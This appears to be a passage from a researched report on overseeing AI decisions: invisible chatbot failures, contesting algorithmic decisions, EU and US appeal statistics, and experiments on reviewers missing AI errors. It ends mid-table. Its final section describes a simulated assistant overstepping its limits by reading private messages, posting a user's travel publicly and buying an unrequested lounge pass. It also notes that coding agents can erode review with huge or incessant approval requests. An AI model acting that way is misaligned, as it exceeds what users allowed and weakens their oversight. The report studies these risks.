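At best, all of these methods show what a user thought of an answer. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. When they checked their labels by hand, they deliberately judged satisfaction and not correctness, so their 75% match only measures agreement about whether the developer was satisfied.

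A user may swear at a chatbot for correctly telling them they missed a deadline. Many complaints aren't about accuracy. In a sample of 1,000 bad cases from UXBench, the main problem was wordiness in 34% and a factual error in 11%, so a reviewer looking for dangerous mistakes would have to read many complaints about long answers.

Users who are misled but satisfied are a bigger problem for oversight, because nothing draws a reviewer's attention to them. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations and found them in 63%. Among the conversations with failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79%, and the failure was clearly visible in only 12%. In one common pattern, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

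These figures need some care because AI models decided what counted as a failure, and 63% of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to object in the chat. But even in longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost guaranteed because no user saw the new answers.

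Failures were most likely to be visible in software development, where users can often run the code and see it break. Google's developers are therefore probably better than most people at noticing errors, and sentiment analysis may work less well on questions about health or law.

Users who notice errors may still seem satisfied. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a participant who sent 16 follow-up messages and estimated that about 10% of what the chatbot wrote was inaccurate, but rated the conversation four out of five. In the paper's pilot, participants reported a failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages, compared with 12% of those without. Follow-up messages are therefore a reason to look more closely at a conversation, though most conversations with them had no reported failure.

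Nam and colleagues propose filtering conversations by sentiment to find the ones worth reading. That seems right, as long as nobody assumes the conversations left out are free of errors.

### Consent to the use of logs

Implicit feedback is valuable partly because people give it without thinking about it. Nam and colleagues note that collecting it automatically avoids many of the biases of lab studies. But automatic collection also means users may not know that a company is judging their mood.

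When the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, leaked in 2026, developers found that it checked messages for phrases such as "wtf" and "this sucks" and logged matches as negative. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that the company uses this signal to see whether people are having a good experience, and shows the results on a dashboard (Tangermann, *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*).

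Counting swear words for a dashboard is fairly harmless, but the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard, writing in Scientific American about the leak, warns that a signal collected for one purpose can end up serving others that users never agreed to. This can happen without bad intentions. For example, Nam and colleagues suggest using the scores to find the most frustrated users and recruit them for further research. That would be useful, but scores meant to measure the assistant would then be used to assess individual users, who in their study were Google's own staff.

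Some researchers ask people's permission before using data about their behaviour. Hong and colleagues used logs only from people who had joined an opt-in programme, and removed identifying details. Chang and colleagues got consent from their workers and did not record video. They warn that their results might encourage companies to track people without asking. A drawback of opt-in collection is that volunteers may behave differently from everyone else.

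Anthropic ran analyses for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR, using about 250,000 conversations for each. Its legal and privacy teams reviewed the planned analyses, and it excluded business customers' data. Internal review of this kind can prevent misuse, but it leaves the decision to the company rather than the user.

A company can put a notice next to a thumbs button explaining what it will store, but users see no such notice when they rephrase a question or move a mouse. The company therefore needs to explain beforehand that it infers feedback from these actions, and let users refuse without losing access to the assistant.

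## How people challenge decisions made about them

Companies can infer a lot from how users behave, but people who apply for a loan or a benefit may never use the system that rejects their application. To get the decision changed, they usually have to appeal, as Marie Noon did in Michigan.

Researchers call a decision contestable if the person it affects can challenge it effectively. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability in terms of information that people can use to demand that an organisation revoke a decision. The paper distinguishes this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. A lender offers recourse when it tells an applicant that another $5,000 of income would have secured the loan. But if the lender recorded the applicant's income wrongly, the applicant needs to contest the decision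 instead.

### The steps of an appeal

To appeal successfully, a person has to find out about the decision, get the reasons and evidence, file a challenge, have someone independent review the case, and receive a remedy. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways this process fails. The table matches them to the steps and adds the earlier problem that people may not know about the decision at all.

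| Step | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the decision | Nobody tells the person | A platform quietly shows someone's posts to fewer people |
| Getting reasons | Opacity | An employer rejects an application without saying why |
| Getting evidence | Explanation without evidence | A lender cites "insufficient credit history", but the applicant can't check this |
| Filing | Evidence without forum | A platform says when it removed a post but offers no way to appeal |
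| Independent review | Forum without standards | Reviewers have no published criteria and can decide as they like |
| Remedy | Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record |

Delay isn't on Stewart's list, though it can make a successful appeal worth much less, as it did for Noon.

A person challenging a decision needs both an explanation and a justification for it. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debts are too high relative to their income, and the justification is that the loan would break the bank's responsible lending policy. The applicant can dispute the explanation by showing that the bank has the wrong figures, or dispute the justification by arguing that a fair lending rule should override the policy. A reviewer who can only correct figures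 cannot help with the second kind of dispute.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that reviewers should have a guaranteed right to see the record of a case, and that the company being challenged should not decide whether they can hear it.

### Why an explanation may not be enough

Stewart examined 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged algorithmic decisions about jobs, credit, benefits and other matters. Among the cases with a final result, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and one of the 11 in which they obtained none. Detailed explanations didn't seem to make up for missing evidence, as challengers lost all four cases in which they received a detailed explanation but no evidence.

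Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The coding may also have widened the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and such claims are probably more likely to win anyway. Even with full access, all six cases against online platforms failed, because a US law, Section 230, shields platforms from many such claims.

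A more basic problem with explanations is that they can reveal a model's mistake about someone similar to the applicant without showing that the decision about the applicant was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets this out mathematically. Many explanation tools change a person's details slightly and record how the model's output changes. Suppose a tool shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. That seems backwards and suggests that the model is wrong about someone with similar details, but it may still be right about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues use counterexamples to show that three common kinds of explanation have this limit, even when the applicant's intuition is sound. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so finding one nearby is weak evidence that this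 decision was wrong.

The clearest example of a stronger challenge is one that shows the input data was wrong. If correcting the data changes the model's output, the organisation must either reverse the decision or doubt its own model. Noon's refusal was probably based on wrong data, since the software had not registered her as disabled. To make this argument, people need to see the data about them and find out what the model outputs with the right values.

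People can also bring evidence that the model never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might show drafts or a version history of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the decision-maker uses it as well as possible. In practice, an organisation rarely has a model of how much drafts should count, so a person has to judge.

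The last kind of evidence they propose is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Imagine that a lender trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve an applicant whom the other 70 would reject. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong. If rejection is correct, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general:

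minimum chance of error = the smaller of the share approving and the share rejecting

This assumes that the input data is correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer one of the models. Freiesleben and colleagues think such disagreement can justify reversing a decision. But the smaller share can never exceed half, so even a 50-50 split doesn't show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. Disagreement alone therefore seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it.

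### Opening a review and reversing a decision

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for evidence. Evidence meets a "triggering standard" if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and an "overturn standard" if it is enough to change the decision. A strange explanation might meet only the first, while a payslip proving that the lender used the wrong income could meet both.

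If an organisation demands proof of error before it will review a decision, it shuts out people whose proof is in the organisation's own files. But if it reversed every decision that looked doubtful, it would reverse many correct ones. It makes sense to require little evidence to start a review and more to reverse a decision, provided that the reviewer can obtain the missing evidence.

Explanations can be more powerful when the complaint is discrimination. Huang and Grote argue that an applicant who would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, can have grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. But that explanation is hard to get, because employers can choose which ones to provide, and those meant for recourse concern things people can change, such as doing another internship. The decision might also change only if the applicant's race and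 sex were both different, and the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people run a limited number of tests themselves. Under Stewart's detailed proposal for doing this, a person would get 50 queries to the version of the model that decided their case. In Stewart's hypothetical example, a hiring tool with a pass mark of 0.60 gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse the rejection.

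People who have just lost a job or a benefit may not know what to test, so Stewart proposes a standard set of 10 to 15 queries for protected characteristics. An employer could also make the test version behave better than the real one, and Stewart suggests unannounced audits to catch this. The scheme seems most useful for systems that produce a score from a few known inputs. It would help less when the decisive fact isn't among the inputs.

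### Social media appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has led to a very large number of appeals. Users can challenge moderation decisions through a platform's internal complaints system (Article 20) and can take disputes to an independent body, generally for free (Article 21). They can challenge the removal of their own posts and also a platform's refusal to remove something they reported.

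The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million internal appeals, 30% of which (almost 50 million) led platforms to reverse their decisions. More recent figures come from Kieran Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an individual's tally of the largest platforms' own reports. In the second half of 2025, these platforms wholly or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed. That total excludes 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which reported no outcomes. The reversal rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the shopping site SHEIN, but platforms define complaints differently, so these rates don't show which platform is more accurate.

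Only 14,989 disputes went to independent bodies in the same six months. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed content, and its staff judge whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can rule in the user's favor by default.

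Appeals Centre Europe received about 12,400 eligible disputes in the year covered by its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. Its staff reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platforms' decisions in 1,714 of them (59%). The overturn rate was 63% when platforms had left up content that someone reported, and 52% when they had removed a user's content. Another 7,378 cases ended in default decisions because the platforms did not send the content.

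Users won 88% of the time if default decisions count as wins, but those decisions are evidence that a platform didn't cooperate, not that it made a mistake. In Maynard's tally, independent bodies decided against platforms in 85.5% of disputes, and default decisions probably account for much of that figure too.

Suspended users had the most trouble getting their content reviewed. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about account suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those cases. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's profile. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provided content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension cases.

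Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith, but they don't have to follow the bodies' decisions. A Romanian user won a dispute over a TikTok suspension, and TikTok said it had carried out the decision. But three civil society groups obtained more than 1,000 decisions about content platforms had left up, and the centre knows of only a handful that platforms have implemented.

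Companies vary widely in how often they comply with dispute bodies' decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, presents 2025 data from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, showing that TikTok handled content in line with its decisions in nearly 90% of cases, compared with around 13% for Meta's platforms. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's growth. But Appeals Centre Europe also reports that users often don't get the remedy.

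These totals measure how platforms' moderation as a whole fares when users challenge it. They don't separate the mistakes of automated filters from those of human moderators, so an engineer would need more detail to fix a filter.

### Health insurance appeals in the United States

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. They often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. In 2024, insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million of these requests, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, the health policy organisation whose newsroom reported Noon's case.

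Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. A partial success could mean that the insurer paid for some of the treatment it had refused. About 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. People choose which denials to appeal, so we can't infer from the success rate how many of the unchallenged denials were wrong.

Some of the successful appeals may not have involved an error by the insurer. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. In that case, the insurer could have been right to refuse at first and to approve once it had the documents, though the patient still had to wait.

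Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the figures combine human and automated reviews, so no one can tell from them whether AI makes more mistakes than staff do. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI.

The table compares insurance markets using 2025 figures from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Medicaid managed care is Medicaid coverage run by private insurers, and people buy their own insurance on the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace.

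| Market | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned | Outside review if the insurer upholds its denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Automatic |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | Not automatic |
| ACA Marketplace | 18% | 43% | Not automatic |

The newer figures cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted them by enrolment, so the 67% doesn't mean that Medicare Advantage appeals have become less successful since 2024.

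Automatic outside review may explain part of the difference between markets. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may look more carefully at appeals because an outsider will check any denial they uphold. If so, outside review also helps people whose cases never reach an outside reviewer. But the markets serve different patients, and insurers don't have to publish results by type of treatment, so other explanations are possible.

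Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals they receive, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% of denials on appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none.

### What stops people from appealing

Some people don't know they can appeal. Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to tell users how they can appeal after acting against their content or account, but Appeals Centre Europe says platforms have made no progress on publicising the independent bodies that handle disputes. The centre received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about seven months. TikTok said it expected to improve its notices by the end of 2025, then did not answer a follow-up letter that December. The law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) warns that companies without accessible appeals risk fines of up to 6% of global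 revenue.

Some people appeal to a body that can't help them. User Rights received 8,749 cases and declared 4,281 inadmissible, around half of those because the dispute fell outside Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or impersonation, and its form must be filled in using one of seven languages. The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, a long time for someone who earns a living from a suspended account.

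Platforms can also penalize users for complaining too much. According to Maynard, they imposed about 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the second half of 2025, and YouTube imposed 1.52 million of those. The DSA allows this in order to prevent abuse. YouTube also reversed few decisions, which could mean that it receives many baseless complaints or that it dismisses complaints too quickly. An outside body could find out by reviewing a sample of the complaints.

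Organisations often resist when people keep challenging a decision. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 real disputes over AI and related systems. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements to a customer. A manager at NEDA, a US eating disorder organisation, accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, and the organisation acknowledged the problem only after others confirmed it. Arkansas made exceptions for individual people who sued over its home-care algorithm but resisted a wider audit. Such exceptions can look like successful appeals while leaving everyone who didn't sue subject to the same fault.

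Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. The people affected then argued that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest cuts to their budgets, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. Fourteen years into the dispute, Idaho still had not fully implemented the replacement.

Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, so their cases over-represent disputes that attracted attention. An organisation that quickly corrects a mistake seldom makes the news. Even in this sample, four disputes ended within a year, including the one over England's exam grades in 2020. In all four, the harm was obvious, people could tell who was responsible, and the institution had an alternative it could easily adopt.

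Support from an organisation helps people challenge decisions. In Stewart's sample, government agencies and well-funded public interest groups obtained evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases. Organisations can also reveal patterns that one person can't see. The Slovak association digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe posts that attacked Roma people, migrants and other groups, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the cases it could review. Since digiQ chose the posts, the 84% figure doesn't measure how often platforms miss hate speech in Slovak, but the cases give platforms a good place to start looking for it.

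### Using AI to help decide appeals

With so many appeals, organisations have a reason to automate some of the work. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system for handling sellers' appeals against restrictions on a large online marketplace. Two of the three authors work at Amazon. One employee makes the first decision on an appeal, and a second re-examines the rejections. The second reviewer often reverses a decision because of extra checks, such as looking up a supplier or confirming an invoice, rather than better reasoning about the same file.

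The system learns from records of past appeals which checks settled similar cases. It then looks in the new file for evidence that would support those checks, and recommends approval, rejection or a request for more information, such as the original purchase invoice.

On past cases, a language model given only the case file agreed with the second reviewer 70.8% of the time. Agreement rose to 87.5% when the model could request more information, and to 95.8% with the full system. The test set probably had only about 25 cases, so each case changed the result by about four percentage points. The scoring also counted a request for information as correct when the file lacked evidence for an essential check.

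The marketplace began using the system in January 2026, and it matched the second reviewer in 132 of the first 136 cases. It never approved a seller whom the reviewer rejected, which protects the marketplace more than the seller. The published breakdown implies that the system rejected one seller whom the reviewer reinstated, and requested more information about three whom the reviewer rejected. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, because if reviewers consistently misjudge some sellers, a system that copies them will still score well.

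Diakopoulos argues that AI systems can't and shouldn't judge challenges to their own decisions, because these challenges involve norms as well as facts. That seems right for the final judgement, especially when someone disputes the rule itself. AI is better suited to finding missing documents, which it can do before anyone appeals. For example, an insurer could use AI to check for missing records before refusing a treatment, then ask the doctor for them.

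## How reviewers judge AI decisions

The outcome of a human review depends on how well the reviewer judges, whether they make the final judgement on an appeal or check an AI system's decisions before they take effect. Reviewers do catch mistakes, but in recent experiments even trained reviewers accepted many errors they had the information to spot.

### What a review screen records

A review screen usually shows the case, the AI's output and perhaps a score or an explanation. The reviewer then chooses from a few options, each of which can mean more than one thing.

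| Choice | What the reviewer does | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Lets the output stand | The reviewer checked it and agreed, or didn't check it |
| Edit | Keeps the output but changes part of it | The output had an error, or the reviewer preferred other wording |
| Override | Replaces the decision with a different one | The AI was wrong, the reviewer was wrong, or the case was an exception |
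| Escalate | Passes the case to someone else | The case is hard, or the reviewer lacks the time or authority to decide it |

Many screens also have a field for the reviewer's reason, either as a code from a list ("wrong income figure") or as free text. Codes are easier to count, but reviewers can use free text to describe a problem that isn't on the list.

A reviewer's reason helps only if the reviewer was asked the right question. Ortmann Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, gives an example from the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that universities use in admissions. Software reports that a test taker is wearing headphones, and a reviewer must choose whether to flag the session. The reviewer sees a hearing aid and clicks "no" to avoid penalising the test taker. If developers treat that click as feedback on the detector, they record an error it didn't make,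 because a hearing aid does look like a headphone. Ortmann Lee would instead ask reviewers separately whether the detection was correct and whether it warrants a violation.

Acceptances are harder to interpret, because a careful reviewer and a careless one leave the same entry in the log. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants in an online experiment often spent surprisingly little time on the AI's explanations. Ortmann Lee points out that people also accept an output and then rewrite or delete it, so a log that records only the acceptance counts a failure as a success. It is better to save the difference between what the AI proposed and what the person kept.

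The time a reviewer spends on a case is weak evidence of how carefully they checked it, since an expert may need only seconds for an easy file. Patterns across cases are more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests looking for reviewers whose checks get shorter while their approval rate stays the same, or who spend no longer on complex cases than on simple ones. The paper also warns that tracking reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance.

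Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary arguing that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Interface design can't meet all of these needs. A designer can add an override button and some information about the system, but managers decide how many cases a reviewer must complete in a day.

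### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

AI-generated explanations meant to counter automation bias can make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

Another remedy is to make people think before they can agree. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative hypothesis before accepting a diagnosis. The usual version for AI decisions is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should prevent anchoring, in which people stay close to the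 first answer they see.

Early results showed that forcing functions reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations did, although people found the most effective ones frustrating. But *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing function did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations.

People can also abandon a correct judgement after seeing a wrong suggestion from an AI. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered alone before seeing the AI's suggestion. In 203 cases, a participant answered correctly and the AI then gave a wrong suggestion. Participants switched to a wrong answer in 94 of these. More might have answered wrongly if they had seen the AI's suggestion before giving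 their own answer.

### A trial with heart recordings

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison group. The researchers recruited 48 people they describe as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half classified the recording alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

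The researchers edited the recommendations so that the AI seemed to break down. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation and did not mention that it would get worse.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who judged before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, while those who saw the answer first scored 65%. The researchers had expected the people who judged first to do better. With only 24 people per group, the gap could be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that judging first made people more accurate.

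The participants who judged first did not get significantly worse at judging alone. From the second block on, their first answers were more accurate than their final ones, so they would have done better to ignore the AI. But they became less sure of those first answers, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

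Human review also lowered accuracy when the AI was working well. In the first block, the AI alone was 90% accurate, nine percentage points more accurate than the participants who used it. Schlicker and colleagues therefore propose two possible tests of successful oversight: the person and the AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the person alone. The participants failed the first test when the AI was good and the second when it was bad.

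A real fault would probably be subtler than a collapse to 0%. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so it is unclear how much of the final drop came from the AI's advice. The blocks also always came in the same order. Participants knew each patient's age group and sex and where on the chest the sound was recorded, but had no vital signs or other clinical information.

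Even so, judging first may be useful because it leaves a record of what people thought before the AI influenced them. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree in 30% of cases with a system that is 90% accurate, and in 75% of cases with one that is always wrong. A hospital that compared first answers with the AI's could notice such a drop in accuracy even if hardly any of its physicians did, but it would have to save the first answers as well as the final ones.

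### Harsh grades with an AI label

Unlike the physicians, who had to pick out an abnormal sound, Greek teachers in another experiment had the information they needed for the right answer on the page. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2, so the proposed grade was always wrong. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm, then asked what grade the work deserved.

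When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.6 points if they thought an algorithm had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

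Teachers therefore corrected a harsh grade less when they believed it came from an AI. The effect is modest, and much of the problem is unrelated to AI, because teachers' grades were also far from the fair one when they were correcting a colleague. But the effect matters for appeals, because a student who gets a 5 has reason to complain if the work was worth an 8, but not if it was worth a 2. The student who complains therefore needs the upward correction that teachers were more reluctant to make when the grade was labeled as an AI's.

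The reason the label had this effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers seeing the algorithm as more competent when it was harsh, but they also report that teachers rated its ability below a colleague's in both scenarios. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been partly justifying what they had just done. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, though some of the differences between groups are uncertain. The staff most confident with technology may therefore not be an organisation's best reviewers.

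Each teacher graded one exercise in a survey, and the grade affected no real student. Real grading has no answer key that marks every element correct or incorrect, and teachers get tired and run short of time. These conditions could make them rely more on the AI or, as Goulas and colleagues note, judge more independently.

### Requiring evidence from outside the AI

Duolingo tested its reviewers during their normal work. One of its AI systems looks for copy-typing, in which a test taker types out text from another source instead of composing an answer. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) took 170 past exam sessions in which neither the software nor the reviewers had found any cheating, attached fake copy-typing alerts, and mixed these sessions in with ones that had real alerts. The experiment did not affect the test takers because they already had their certified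 results.

Reviewers rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. According to Ortmann Lee, these reviewers consistently scored above 90% on Duolingo's accuracy measures, so ordinary quality checks had not revealed this weakness.

In March 2025 Duolingo changed the instructions, removing irregular typing from the list of suspicious behaviours. The detector itself works from typing patterns, so a reviewer who cited odd typing was partly repeating the AI's own evidence. The new guidelines added external resources, such as notes, to the list and told reviewers to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July with 170 different sessions, reviewers rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

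The overall rates hide large differences between test takers. Under the old guidelines, reviewers rejected an estimated 68% of fake alerts about Western test takers, 40% of those about Indian test takers and 18% of those about Chinese test takers. Under the new guidelines, the figures were 87%, 58% and 71%. There were only 15 to 30 people in each group, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

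Reviewers also became more likely to reject genuine alerts, up from 9% to 13%. Belzak and colleagues treat this as a possible drawback, since some cheats may have escaped, but say they can't tell whether the extra rejections were mistakes. The extra rejections could all have been correct. Suppose 18% of genuine alerts were false alarms, and reviewers rejected these at the same rate as the fake ones and upheld all the rest. The rejection rate would then have risen from 9% to about 13% with no more cheats escaping than before. This is the most favourable reading, and testing it would require confirmed cases of cheating.

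The two rounds took place five months apart, and Duolingo did not randomly assign reviewers to old or new guidelines, so something besides the guidelines may have changed in the meantime. All three researchers work for Duolingo, which has an interest in showing that its reviewers can improve, though the company published an unflattering first result.

Designers can also show reviewers the AI's reasoning. *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Buck, Knehr and colleagues, 2025, presented at the ICIS information systems conference) describes a randomised online experiment in which people gave feedback on an AI's image classifications. One group saw only the AI's predictions, and the other also saw explanations. The explanations made people more engaged but also made their feedback more closely resemble the AI's reasoning.

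The greater engagement is encouraging, but the resemblance could be a bad sign. If the AI's reasoning was sound, people may have understood it better and given more precise feedback. But they may also have repeated any faults in it, and a developer who trained on their feedback would reinforce those faults. Buck and colleagues report how much people engaged and what their feedback contained, but not whether they caught more errors.

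### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Reviewers | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 physicians and final-year medical students | Whether they judged before or after seeing the AI's answer | No gain in accuracy from judging first |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | Whether a wrong grade came from a colleague or an algorithm, and whether it was harsh or generous | Weaker correction of harsh grades with the AI label |
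| Belzak and colleagues | Duolingo's exam reviewers | The guidelines for upholding an alert | Rejection of fake alerts rose from 50% to 71% |
| Buck and colleagues | Online participants | Whether they saw explanations | More engagement, and feedback closer to the AI's reasoning |

The most important difference is probably what reviewers had to do when they disagreed with the AI. In the heart sound trial, people who judged first could only listen to the same recording again and choose between their own opinion and the AI's. Duolingo's reviewers had a video of the test taker, which the typing detector did not use, and a rule for what to do if the video showed nothing. They didn't need to feel more confident than the AI to reject its alert.

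That can't be the whole explanation, because the teachers also had clear evidence that the grade was wrong, and many still didn't fully correct it. But nobody told them the grade had to match the marked answers. Reviewers may need both clear evidence and an instruction to base their decision on it.

The Duolingo result may also be easier to achieve. Every fake alert was a false alarm, so any instruction that made reviewers more sceptical would have improved their score. The same instruction would not help catch cheats the software missed, because reviewers never see an alert about them. The heart sound AI made both kinds of mistake, so general scepticism would not have helped physicians decide which way to change their answer.

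Reviewers can also make errors by being too sceptical of AI. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI system correctly identified every case of a serious heart valve disease, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of them. The cardiologists' reporting changed little after they saw the AI's advice, and the most experienced were especially likely to stick to their usual patterns. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people checking facts online gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. However, they also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer's decision to accept or override the AI therefore doesn't prove whether the AI was right.

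What reviewers hear about a system beforehand may also affect how they judge its decisions. Schlicker's participants heard that the AI was 96% accurate. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which 93% of participants who had been warned that the AI could be wrong later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't been warned. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often it was wrong. Warnings are easy to add, so it makes sense to give reviewers one along with any accuracy figure, but a general warning doesn't show which decisions are wrong.

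### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent that books travel or edits files can cause harm before anyone complains, so many agents ask for permission first. The user then becomes a reviewer, often without training and in the middle of another task. According to Ortmann Lee, coding agents can undermine this review by presenting one enormous set of changes, which encourages developers to approve first and look later, or by asking about every file, which gets developers into the habit of clicking "yes".

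*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of granting permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages, posting publicly that the user was travelling, and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

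One group of users approved or denied every action. In the second group, a separate AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. Users in the third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | Average number of requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked |
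|---|---|---|---|
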